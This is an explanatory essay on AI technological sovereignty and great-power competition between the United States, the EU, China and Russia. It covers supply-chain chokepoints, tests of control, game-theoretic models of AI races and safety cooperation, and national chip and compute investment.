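# Technological Sovereignty and AI Competition between the United States, the European Union, China and Russia, and Their Effect on Cooperation

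## What technological sovereignty in AI means

Technological sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of a bloc such as the European Union, to obtain, run and shape the technologies it needs without depending on others in ways they can exploit. AI sovereignty is this ability applied to artificial intelligence, meaning control over the chips, data centres, data, models and rules on which a country's AI relies. The United States, the European Union, China and Russia all pursue it in some form. To differing degrees, they fund factories and data centres at home, regulate the AI that operates on their territory, keep technology from rivals and sell their own abroad. They also face dangers that cross borders, including the misuse of AI models and attacks on computer networks. Sovereignty policies can make it easier or harder for the four to deal with these dangers together, and much depends on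 what each government means by sovereignty.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, defines sovereignty in its classical sense as supreme authority within a territory. China's government applied the idea to the internet in a 2010 white paper, claiming authority over it inside China's borders. In Europe, "digital sovereignty" developed through laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and meant the freedom of choice of society as a whole as well as the authority of the state. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes AI sovereignty as extending both the Chinese and the European claims from content and data to everything that AI is made of. This includes physical things, such as chips and electricity, which a government cannot acquire by passing a law.

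### Where the definitions part

Scholars were arguing over the meaning of technological sovereignty well before the present AI boom. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 references, summarises the main positions. On Tran's account, Edler and co-authors (2023) treat technology sovereignty as an aim of innovation policy, in which a government keeps room to act without having to end its mutual dependence with others. Couture and Toupin (2019) examine how states, Indigenous communities, social movements and ordinary users of technology use the term "digital sovereignty". Fratini and co-authors (2024) reviewed 271 articles and sorted them into four models: rights-based, market-oriented, centralisation and state-based. They found that none both covered governance broadly and responded well enough to technological, geopolitical and social change.

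The most important policy disagreement about technological sovereignty in AI is whether it means making everything domestically, choosing freely among suppliers, or having final legal authority.

Autarky means making everything domestically. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) calls this the "harder" notion of sovereignty and judges it unaffordable for most countries. Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, go further and call it structurally infeasible for almost any country. Those institutions' donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have an interest in governments continuing to buy from abroad. But the Stanford paper reaches much the same view, and the structure of the supply chain supports it.

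Under the "softer" notion, a sovereign country buys abroad but can still choose its dependencies and, if necessary, rearrange them. This is close to Edler's position. It requires more than a legal right to leave a supplier, since a government may have that right but no practicable way to use it. Tran gives the case of a public service that wants to leave its cloud provider. Its staff may have to rewrite applications for a different interface, transfer large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities, rebuild the models they had adapted and learn new tools.

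Regulators are most familiar with sovereignty as legal control, meaning that courts and agencies have authority over the data and systems on their territory. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes this "legal sovereignty" from "operational sovereignty", the ability to see what a system is doing, decide and act on it. Cruzes, an engineer at the network-equipment maker Ciena who writes in a personal capacity, thinks operational sovereignty determines who can actually run AI at scale.

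Governments can fairly call different policies sovereign, because a policy may strengthen one aspect of sovereignty while weakening another. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) compares the EU, which has proposed to keep foreign cloud providers out of sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts data centres of both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba. The EU would gain legal control, but it would face higher costs and, for a time, have weaker technology. Malaysia can leave either supplier, but it exposes infrastructure on its own soil to the law of two foreign powers.

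Part of the difficulty is that states have always used the word "sovereignty" to mean several things. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between four of them: control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outsiders from that authority, and recognition by other states. A rule that data must stay in the country is a form of border control. A national language model is more often meant to exclude outsiders. South Korean efforts to build one gained momentum after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which Seoul regards as its own, as disputed territory. Joining an international AI partnership can be a bid for recognition. A policy can serve one of these aims and damage another. The Stanford scholars point out that strict data localisation may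 give regulators more power but limit research with foreign partners.

### The supply chain, layer by layer

AI rests on a chain of industries, and control means something different in each. The picture that follows draws mainly on Tanner and colleagues.

Minerals are at the bottom of the AI supply chain. Australia and Chile are key sources of lithium, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a key source of cobalt. China dominates mineral refining and rare earth mining. A mine gives a country little independence if the ore has to go to China for processing. To control its supply, a country would need both mines and refineries, at home or in friendly countries, and a stockpile large enough to outlast an embargo.

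The next layer is the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. A part of the supply chain with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because they can deny it to everyone else. To control this layer, a country would have to build such machines itself, or at least be sure it could buy them and get the spare parts and engineers that keep them running. The EU is home to one of the strongest chokepoints in the chain but still imports most of its digital technology, so its leverage over others has not made it self-sufficient.

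AI chips depend on several industries. US firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and South Korea supplies memory. To control its own supply, a country would need the designs, an advanced factory, the memory and the software that programmers use to run the chips. Customers who leave Nvidia for a rival such as AMD have to rewrite a lot of code, so even a country with a second supplier available may find switching too expensive.

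Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out their use. To control this layer, a government needs land, electricity, cooling, network cables and trusted people with administrator access to the machines. Cruzes explains why money cannot quickly make up for a lack of these. Once a rack of equipment draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, which is now common, air can no longer cool it and operators have to use liquid. Training a large model also links thousands of chips so tightly that operators cannot move the job to wherever power is available. A region with a weak grid might therefore be able to analyse data in batches overnight but not to train a large model.

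Technological sovereignty in AI also concerns models and the data that shape them. The developer of a closed model keeps the trained parameters and can cut off customers' access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt a copy that nobody can take back. However, a country using such a copy still depends on the publisher for the next version, unless it has the researchers, data and chips to train a successor itself.

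The top layer consists of applications, such as a tax office's assistant or a hospital's image reader. Tanner and colleagues think most countries can realistically exercise sovereignty at this layer, because local language, law and needs matter more than scale. Control would mean owning the application's code and records, with a contract and design that let the owner replace the underlying model, though the application would still inherit every weakness in the layers below it.

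Dependence also gives power to those who are depended on. Tran cites Farrell and Newman (2019), who showed how actors at the centre of global networks use other people's dependence on them as leverage. This is why rankings of national strength can mislead. Tanner and colleagues place China among the leaders in every layer, and the United States in every layer except physical inputs such as minerals. Russia is absent from their map of leading countries. But they award points for a place in the top five of various datasets, which measures size rather than dependence. China counts as a leader in compute hardware because of its designs, although its chipmakers lag behind Nvidia and cannot freely buy the best manufacturing equipment.

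### Four tests of control

Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, is the layer of AI for which researchers have developed the clearest tests of sovereignty. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory, what nationality the data centres' owners are, and what nationality the chip makers are. They applied these tests to nine cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market and, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in only 33 countries. Debates over cloud services have added a fourth test: whose law can compel the data centres' owners.

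A US cloud company's data centre near Frankfurt, filled with US-designed chips, would pass a territorial test of sovereignty because it is subject to German and EU law and customers can keep their data in the country.

It fails the ownership test because managers in the United States decide whether to expand it, what to charge and, ultimately, whether to keep serving a customer.

It also fails the test for chips, since replacements and the next generation come from a US supplier. These chips are subject to US export controls, which forbid a sale abroad or require a licence for it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of such controls on Nvidia's chips. The test is coarse, though. A "US" chip is made in a Taiwanese factory that uses Dutch machines, so the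 designer's nationality identifies only one of the governments that could interrupt supply.

On the fourth test, an American-owned data centre in the EU is subject to both EU and US law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can require an American company to hand over data it stores anywhere in the world. *Sovereign Compute*, a commentary on the history of the idea, recalls that in June 2025 Microsoft's French subsidiary conceded under oath at a French Senate hearing that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from the US authorities. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) concludes more generally, from studies of compute, that judging control by where data are stored can overestimate it.

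The tests measure exposure, not how likely Washington is to use it, for example by cutting off services in Frankfurt. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to compensate customers if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an admission that the exposure exists. That seems right, because the companies would be unlikely to offer compensation for something that could not happen.

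A data centre can fail on ownership, law or technology without failing on all three. In France, the firms S3NS and Bleu run clouds on technology from Google and Microsoft respectively. French companies control both firms, and the arrangement aims to put the operator beyond the reach of US data requests. This resolves the ownership problem and much of the legal one, but the underlying technology remains American. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud changes less. Staff resident in the EU run it separately from Amazon's worldwide network, but Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge its legal protection to be narrower. For defence work, some governments buy systems with no connection to the supplier's network.

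Which failures matter depends on how a government defines sovereignty. A government that wants final legal authority will worry about territory and law, and one that wants autarky will worry about ownership and chips. A government that wants free choice among suppliers would need to ask how quickly its hospitals and ministries could switch, which none of the four tests covers.

### The case against the label

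Companies now use the idea of sovereignty to sell AI products. In November 2023 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A country could meet that definition while buying all its chips from Nvidia. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that sovereign AI accounts for roughly $30 billion, or 14 per cent, of Nvidia's revenue.

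Critics call this "sovereignty-washing", a term that France's digital minister applied to American cloud partnerships in 2025. Yew and colleagues find a precedent in oil. Western companies in the Middle East took local names and spoke of partnership, but their contracts kept them in control. When later agreements gave the producing countries formal ownership, governments without the expertise to scrutinise the companies' operations still had little more than token authority. Proponents of the comparison concede that it is limited, because the oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies come to sell one. It is strongest as a warning that a ministry without the expertise to examine an AI system it has bought does not control that system, whatever the contract says.

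Defenders of these products can point to real gains. Meinhardt and colleagues, who are critical of the marketing, found that most of the offerings from five big US firms keep citizens' data and government records in the buyer's country, and that many give local developers their first proper access to AI chips. But the products do not make buyers independent of the United States, and switching supplier hardly helps, because the most capable rivals are also American. Britain experienced this dependence when OpenAI decided on its own to shelve its planned data-centre project there.

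Even sincere sovereignty projects can leave a country dependent. If it controls two of the six layers, a supplier in any of the others can still halt its AI work, and the Stanford scholars warn that limited control may create a false sense of security. *Re-Coding Agency* (2025), the think tank New America's account of its symposium series, describes much of what is called AI sovereignty as "political theater" that hides dependence.

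The usual answer is that countries can have only partial control, and that partial control still has value. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, want governments to stop choosing between fully closed and fully open systems and to ask which partial arrangement serves which purpose. Tanner and colleagues call their version "managed interdependence". Governments would map the dependencies in each layer, find second suppliers where feasible, and require common standards so that parts can be exchanged. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes more specifically that countries pool a deliberately small amount of their own compute, just enough to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a regulator with no fallback can hardly threaten to expel the only supplier. But the reserve would change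 a negotiation only if it were large enough and ready to use, for example if it could keep emergency services running for a month. A showpiece supercomputer with no trained staff would not be enough.

Technological sovereignty also has drawbacks. The best models use foreign data, chips and open-source software, and *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes the dilemma that national policies may damage the exchange on which progress depends. Tanner and colleagues add that governments can use the language of sovereignty to justify censorship and surveillance.

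For the United States, AI sovereignty means American leadership at home and, for other countries, buying an American AI stack and running it under their own control. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, presented it this way in India in February 2026, according to the commentary *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. For the European Union, sovereignty means the power to set the rules in its own market and to keep sensitive work out of foreign hands. For China, it means state authority over information and technology inside its borders and a supply chain that no foreign government can cut. For Russia, which is under Western sanctions, it mainly means being able to do without Western suppliers.

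## Why rivals may or may not cooperate on AI safety

The four powers want control over AI partly to protect themselves from one another, but a measure that makes one safer can make the others feel less safe. If the United States buys more AI chips to defend its computer networks, China may worry about their other uses and buy more of its own. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. It gives rivals a reason not to cooperate on AI safety even when cooperation would benefit them all.

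### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis traced the difficulty of cooperation between states to the lack of any authority above them that can make and enforce international law. A state that cooperates may face disaster if the others do not. Because every state knows this, all can end up worse off than they need to be, even if all would be content to leave things as they are. Jervis borrowed an example from Rousseau in which hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest go hungry.

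States cooperate more easily when they lose little if others cheat, gain little by cheating, and expect each other to cooperate. Cooperation is also easier when defence is stronger than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can repair them, can also find flaws in an enemy's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of those capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore both believe that they would win a confrontation.

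Analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. Some fear it could help design biological weapons or locate an enemy's nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even an attempt by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to disarm a nuclear power. But even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to act in a crisis.

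### Weaponized interdependence

Many scholars expected trade to ease such fears. Liberals such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye thought global networks would make countries depend on one another and so hesitate to harm their partners. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that this dependence is often lopsided and that governments can use it as a weapon.

Farrell and Newman argue that banks and internet firms want efficient networks, and newcomers tend to join where others already are, so traffic comes to run through a few hubs. Most of these hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can see everyone. It can also shut others out of the hub, which they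 call the chokepoint effect.

To use a network hub against other countries, a government needs both authority over the hub and institutions able to exercise that authority. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States could oblige its internet companies to hand over information, but it had no institution that could order them to cut other countries off. In finance, Washington and its European allies could both obtain information and cut countries off through SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international transfers. The EU could not do this alone because it had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act on SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously.

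AI offers two kinds of leverage. American ownership of a cloud service may let Washington see foreign data, and Washington can also withhold American chips. But Fishman (Foreign Affairs, 2026) points out that a country needs a near-monopoly, not just a lead in the market, to control a chokepoint. Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths.

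Farrell and Newman also expected the targets to respond by reducing their dependence. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. After Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT during the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were cutting the branch they sat on, because sanctions encouraged others to set up their own payment systems. Farrell and Newman expected a faster break if US allies in Europe, which control hubs or could build their own, decided that Washington was abusing its position.

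By 2025, the United States and China each had economic leverage over the other. *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs that year, describes a United States that is learning what it is like to be the target of economic coercion. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell's summary of the article, cites a speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio admitted that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths.

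Mutual chokepoints could in principle support cooperation, since each side could punish the other for breaking an agreement. They could also weaken it, because every use of a chokepoint gives the target a reason to build a substitute. Once the substitute works, the threat is gone and the target has one less reason to keep the agreement.

### A game of restraint

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how much each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Each of two powers either restrains its AI development until it is safe or races ahead. The table gives one power's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

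| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The choice between racing to develop AI and showing restraint for the sake of safety can be modelled as a stag hunt, a game that comes from Rousseau. Suppose each power gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival shows restraint. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 2/3. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will therefore still race if each thinks the other has only a 60 per cent chance of showing restraint.

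Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than the 4*p* expected from restraint for every value of *p*. Trust cannot solve this problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint would do better to race.

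Detection can make restraint worthwhile even if monitoring is imperfect, though weak monitoring may achieve nothing. Suppose the two powers have an agreement whose monitors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a lone racer, and a racer they catch loses 4. The lone racer's average payoff falls from 5 to 3, and the threshold for restraint returns to 2/3. With a 75 per cent chance of detection, the threshold would be 1/2. With a 25 per cent chance, the lone racer would still average 4, so racing would be at least as good as restraint however much the two sides trusted each other.

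The example assumes that only a lone racer is punished. If both race, neither is in a good position to punish the other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a similar penalty in a race of many rounds. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. If others find out that it ignored them, nobody adopts its products and it earns nothing. A government that breaks an agreement in secret military work has no customers to lose, so other governments would have to punish it themselves, at some harm to their own interests.

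### The race model

The game allows each side only two choices, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets competitors choose how careful to be. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

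In one model of an AI race, a team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that governments could come close to the second attitude. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

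The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions, because differences in skill usually decide the race. When μ is near zero, the only equilibrium (where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone) is for every team to take no precautions.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of the *n* teams then wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if μ/(*en*) exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. More enmity or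 more teams therefore mean less safety.

If capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it has to take enough risk to discourage the second-placed team from challenging it. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the bigger gambles. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

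| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information generally makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are neck and neck have a reason to cut corners. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When both μ and enmity are low, however, full information, where teams know everyone's capability, can be safer than private information, where they know only their own. With two teams, a μ of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.25, the risk is 73 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with full information. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but with private information and a high μ it lowers it, because the winner is then less likely to be one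 of the weak teams that gamble.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. The teams in their model also choose a safety level only once, whereas governments can watch each other and react. For both reasons, the model does not show that governments should keep information from each other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which firms can react to each other. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, and either can pause. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end all their future profits. When this risk is low, the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them both at a safe pace permanently. When it is high, the firms can sustain pacing, in which the leader waits for safety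 knowledge to catch up, and all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either can happen, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in the stag hunt. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing, but a race remains possible even when safety progress almost keeps up with the fastest possible development.

This model and the older one reach opposite conclusions about the effect of information. In this model, a firm that can hide its newest capabilities for a while before releasing them can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to abandon pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China, though they modelled profit-seeking firms. Their model seems more applicable to states in a long competition, because a government can change course when it sees a rival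 speeding up. The older result still matters for a final sprint in which nobody has time to react.

### Can a lead buy safety?

In the race with public capabilities, the winner's safety level was Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity. Technology restrictions could increase both the lead, as supporters expect, and enmity, as critics expect. For example, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If a restriction widens the lead to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.8. If enmity also rises, to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a longer lead would not by itself prove that a restriction had made anyone safer.

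Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 for a US lead in AI. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it, for example by devoting extra work to alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend). Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The argument has some force, because a developer two years ahead can stop for six months with much less risk of being overtaken than one with a rival just behind it.

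Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing uses up the time that safety work needs. They draw on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe only while the level of AI capability a developer has reached stays below its "safety range", the highest level it can handle safely. When capability is about to exceed that range, the developer has to hold back, which is harder in a race. Racing also shortens the time spent at each level of capability, so researchers have made less progress on safety by the time the next level arrives.

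This objection is strong against a country that gets its lead by speeding up, but weaker against one that slows its rival down, for example by denying it chips. The best version of the argument for restrictions is that they create a lead without taking time from the leader's own researchers.

Critics reply that a country that cannot buy a technology will invest in making it. If Farrell and Newman are right about this, the lead will shrink as the rival's substitutes improve. The restricting government may also see less of what its rival is doing, because the work moves away from hubs it can observe. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, that would make mutual pacing harder just as the lead runs out. How quickly the lead shrinks is an empirical question, and American chip controls are the main test. The country that holds a lead may also prefer to extend it rather than use it to be careful.

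Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, treat restrictions as part of a wider spiral. Their causal-loop diagram shows which quantities raise or lower others. In it, a country's power in AI comes from its compute, which depends on chips, electricity and water. New frontier models also need data and skilled workers. As AI use grows, one of these resources runs short, the country invests in more of it, and growth resumes until the next shortage. Some resources take longer to expand than others, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power stations.

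Rivalry adds a second set of feedback loops. When a government feels threatened by an adversary's AI, it puts more workers, water and electricity into its own, and it may try to damage the adversary's supply. The adversary faces the same choice, so each side's precautions increase the other's fear. Governments can do this damage through economic coercion, cyberattacks, campaigns that stir up local opposition to data centres, or weapons. On 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and it later threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre there.

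The strongest objection to this model is that it assumes much of what it appears to show. Clancy and Naugle start from the premise that AI becomes an instrument of national power and that strategic competition follows. They call the model preliminary and have not yet simulated it, so the strength of each loop is unknown. Their loops also leave out accidents that would harm both sides, and the risk of such accidents is what makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If Clancy and Naugle included that risk, a rival's progress might give a government a reason to negotiate as well as a reason to build.

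Rendall and colleagues reject racing from strength altogether because of what they call its triple risk. The United States might lose, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of AI, in which case neither country would win. They see a risk of war because states have attacked before when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a flashpoint. They ask how Aschenbrenner's plan would get the United States to superintelligence without China attacking first, and how Washington would then impose its terms without unacceptable losses. They doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety, given how little concern it has shown about alignment. They also see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race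 could start one.

The strongest reply is that a country that declines to race may end up as the only one holding back. Washington can't learn enough about China's intentions from its public conduct, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and easy to hide, and in the game above a government had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. Rendall and colleagues concede that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. They also accept that better algorithms are likely in the long run to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so limits on development would not last forever. Someone defending the American lead can argue that if superintelligence is coming anyway, the most careful country should get there first, but a Chinese official who thinks China is the more careful country has the same reason to race.

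Rendall and colleagues find sharing alignment research the most promising alternative, and it needs less trust. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the first version of the game, such sharing would raise the payoff for cooperating alone. If that payoff were 2 instead of 0, cooperation would be worth 2 + 2*p* against 2 + *p* for racing, so it would be the better choice if there was any chance that the rival would cooperate too. However, a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to a rival's army, and a government that suspected this would again value cooperating alone at close to 0.

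## Building chips, computing capacity and models at home

A government that fears being cut off from foreign technology or falling behind in a race can try to build what it needs at home. All four powers do this, in different ways. The United States relies mainly on private companies. China directs state money to the parts of the supply chain where foreigners could stop its work. The European Union subsidises chip factories and now wants public authorities to buy more European cloud services. Russia trains its own models but runs the large ones on foreign chips.

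| | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making, share of world total | 10% (2022) | under 10% | 24% (2022) | very small |
| Data centres' electricity use, share of world total (2024) | 45% | 15% (all of Europe) | 25% | part of the remaining 15% |
| Investment | about $400 billion in 2025, by four companies | €422 billion sought, over up to ten years | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in the largest state chip fund | government has yet to set the terms of its support |
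| Leading model families | GPT, Claude, Gemini | Mistral | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi | GigaChat, YandexGPT |

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, and the Boston Consulting Group estimated the American and Chinese chip shares, which measure factory capacity, while the EU share measures production. The electricity shares come from the International Energy Agency and include data centres that do no AI work. The investment row requires the most care because it compares money that companies have already spent with money that the EU hopes to attract and the capital of a single Chinese fund.

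### The United States

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, mostly in data centres and the chips inside them. Some of that money went abroad, and Amazon's share includes warehouses, but no government programme is nearly as large. Washington mainly tries to make construction easier. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. An executive order signed the same day offers quicker federal approval to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

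The US government also subsidises chip factories. American firms design the leading AI chips, but the country's share of world chip-making capacity fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022. That year it made none of the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres (an industry label for chip generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones). The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants and a 25 per cent tax credit, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025.

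The subsidies have had mixed results. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started producing 4-nanometre chips in Arizona around the end of 2024 and plans to invest $165 billion in the United States. Intel, the main American candidate to rival TSMC, fell so far behind that in August 2025 the government converted its remaining grants into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company.

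The Arizona factory brings chip production to the United States, but a Taiwanese company owns it and depends on Dutch machines. In 2025 its wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. The United States also relies on South Korean memory and Chinese rare earths. It has therefore reduced its exposure to a war or blockade that stops Taiwan's factories more than its dependence on foreign firms. Its data centres also depend on investors' patience, since companies can stop building if they no longer expect a profit.

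### China

The Communist Party's guidelines for China's 2026–2030 five-year plan, issued in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. The state pays for this partly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its third phase, set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan from the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors, is larger than either of the first two.

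The AI Plus initiative, which China's cabinet launched in August 2025, aims to increase demand for AI. Its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, in fields from factories to public services. Officials could meet these targets by counting almost any device with a chatbot, but widespread use gives Chinese developers customers and revenue, and chipmakers a reason to expand.

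Chips are harder to produce at home than computing capacity or models. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes 7-nanometre chips with an older type of lithography. It has to expose some layers several times to draw lines that the newer machines print in one pass. Each extra pass takes up machine time and can introduce defects, so SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer and each one costs more to make.

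Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips, makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, while the Nvidia system that the consultancy SemiAnalysis compared it with in 2025 has 72. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power and drew about 3.9 times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per calculation. China has plenty of electricity and can sustain this for a while. Chip supply is a tighter limit, because the design needs five times as many chips from factories that are already the weak point.

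Chinese companies have nevertheless produced some of the world's strongest open-weight models, though many of these companies trained them on Nvidia chips. Chinese industry still depends on foreign chipmaking machines, on advanced memory, and on the software that makes Nvidia's chips easy to program.

### The European Union's package

The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026. It contains two bills, Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), as well as a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digital technology in energy. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026), the Commission thinks Europe takes too much risk by buying more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services and infrastructure from abroad.

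Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for semiconductors, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and the large computing sites called AI gigafactories, and €2 billion for open source. These add up to €422 billion if the categories do not overlap. Most are mobilisation targets, meaning the Commission counts money it hopes others will invest. Even if all the money arrives, the EU would take up to a decade to raise about as much as four American companies spent in one year.

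### Chips Act 2.0

The EU passed its first Chips Act in 2023 to raise its share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030. It will almost certainly miss that target. The European Court of Auditors said so in 2025, and the Commission itself expects a share of 11.7 per cent. *Chips Act 2.0 darf Villach nicht hinter Prestigefabriken anstellen* (2026), a press release from Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ), which opposes central control of the funds, cites both assessments. The best-known failure was at Magdeburg, where Intel cancelled a factory in 2025 despite the German government's offer of €9.9 billion towards it.

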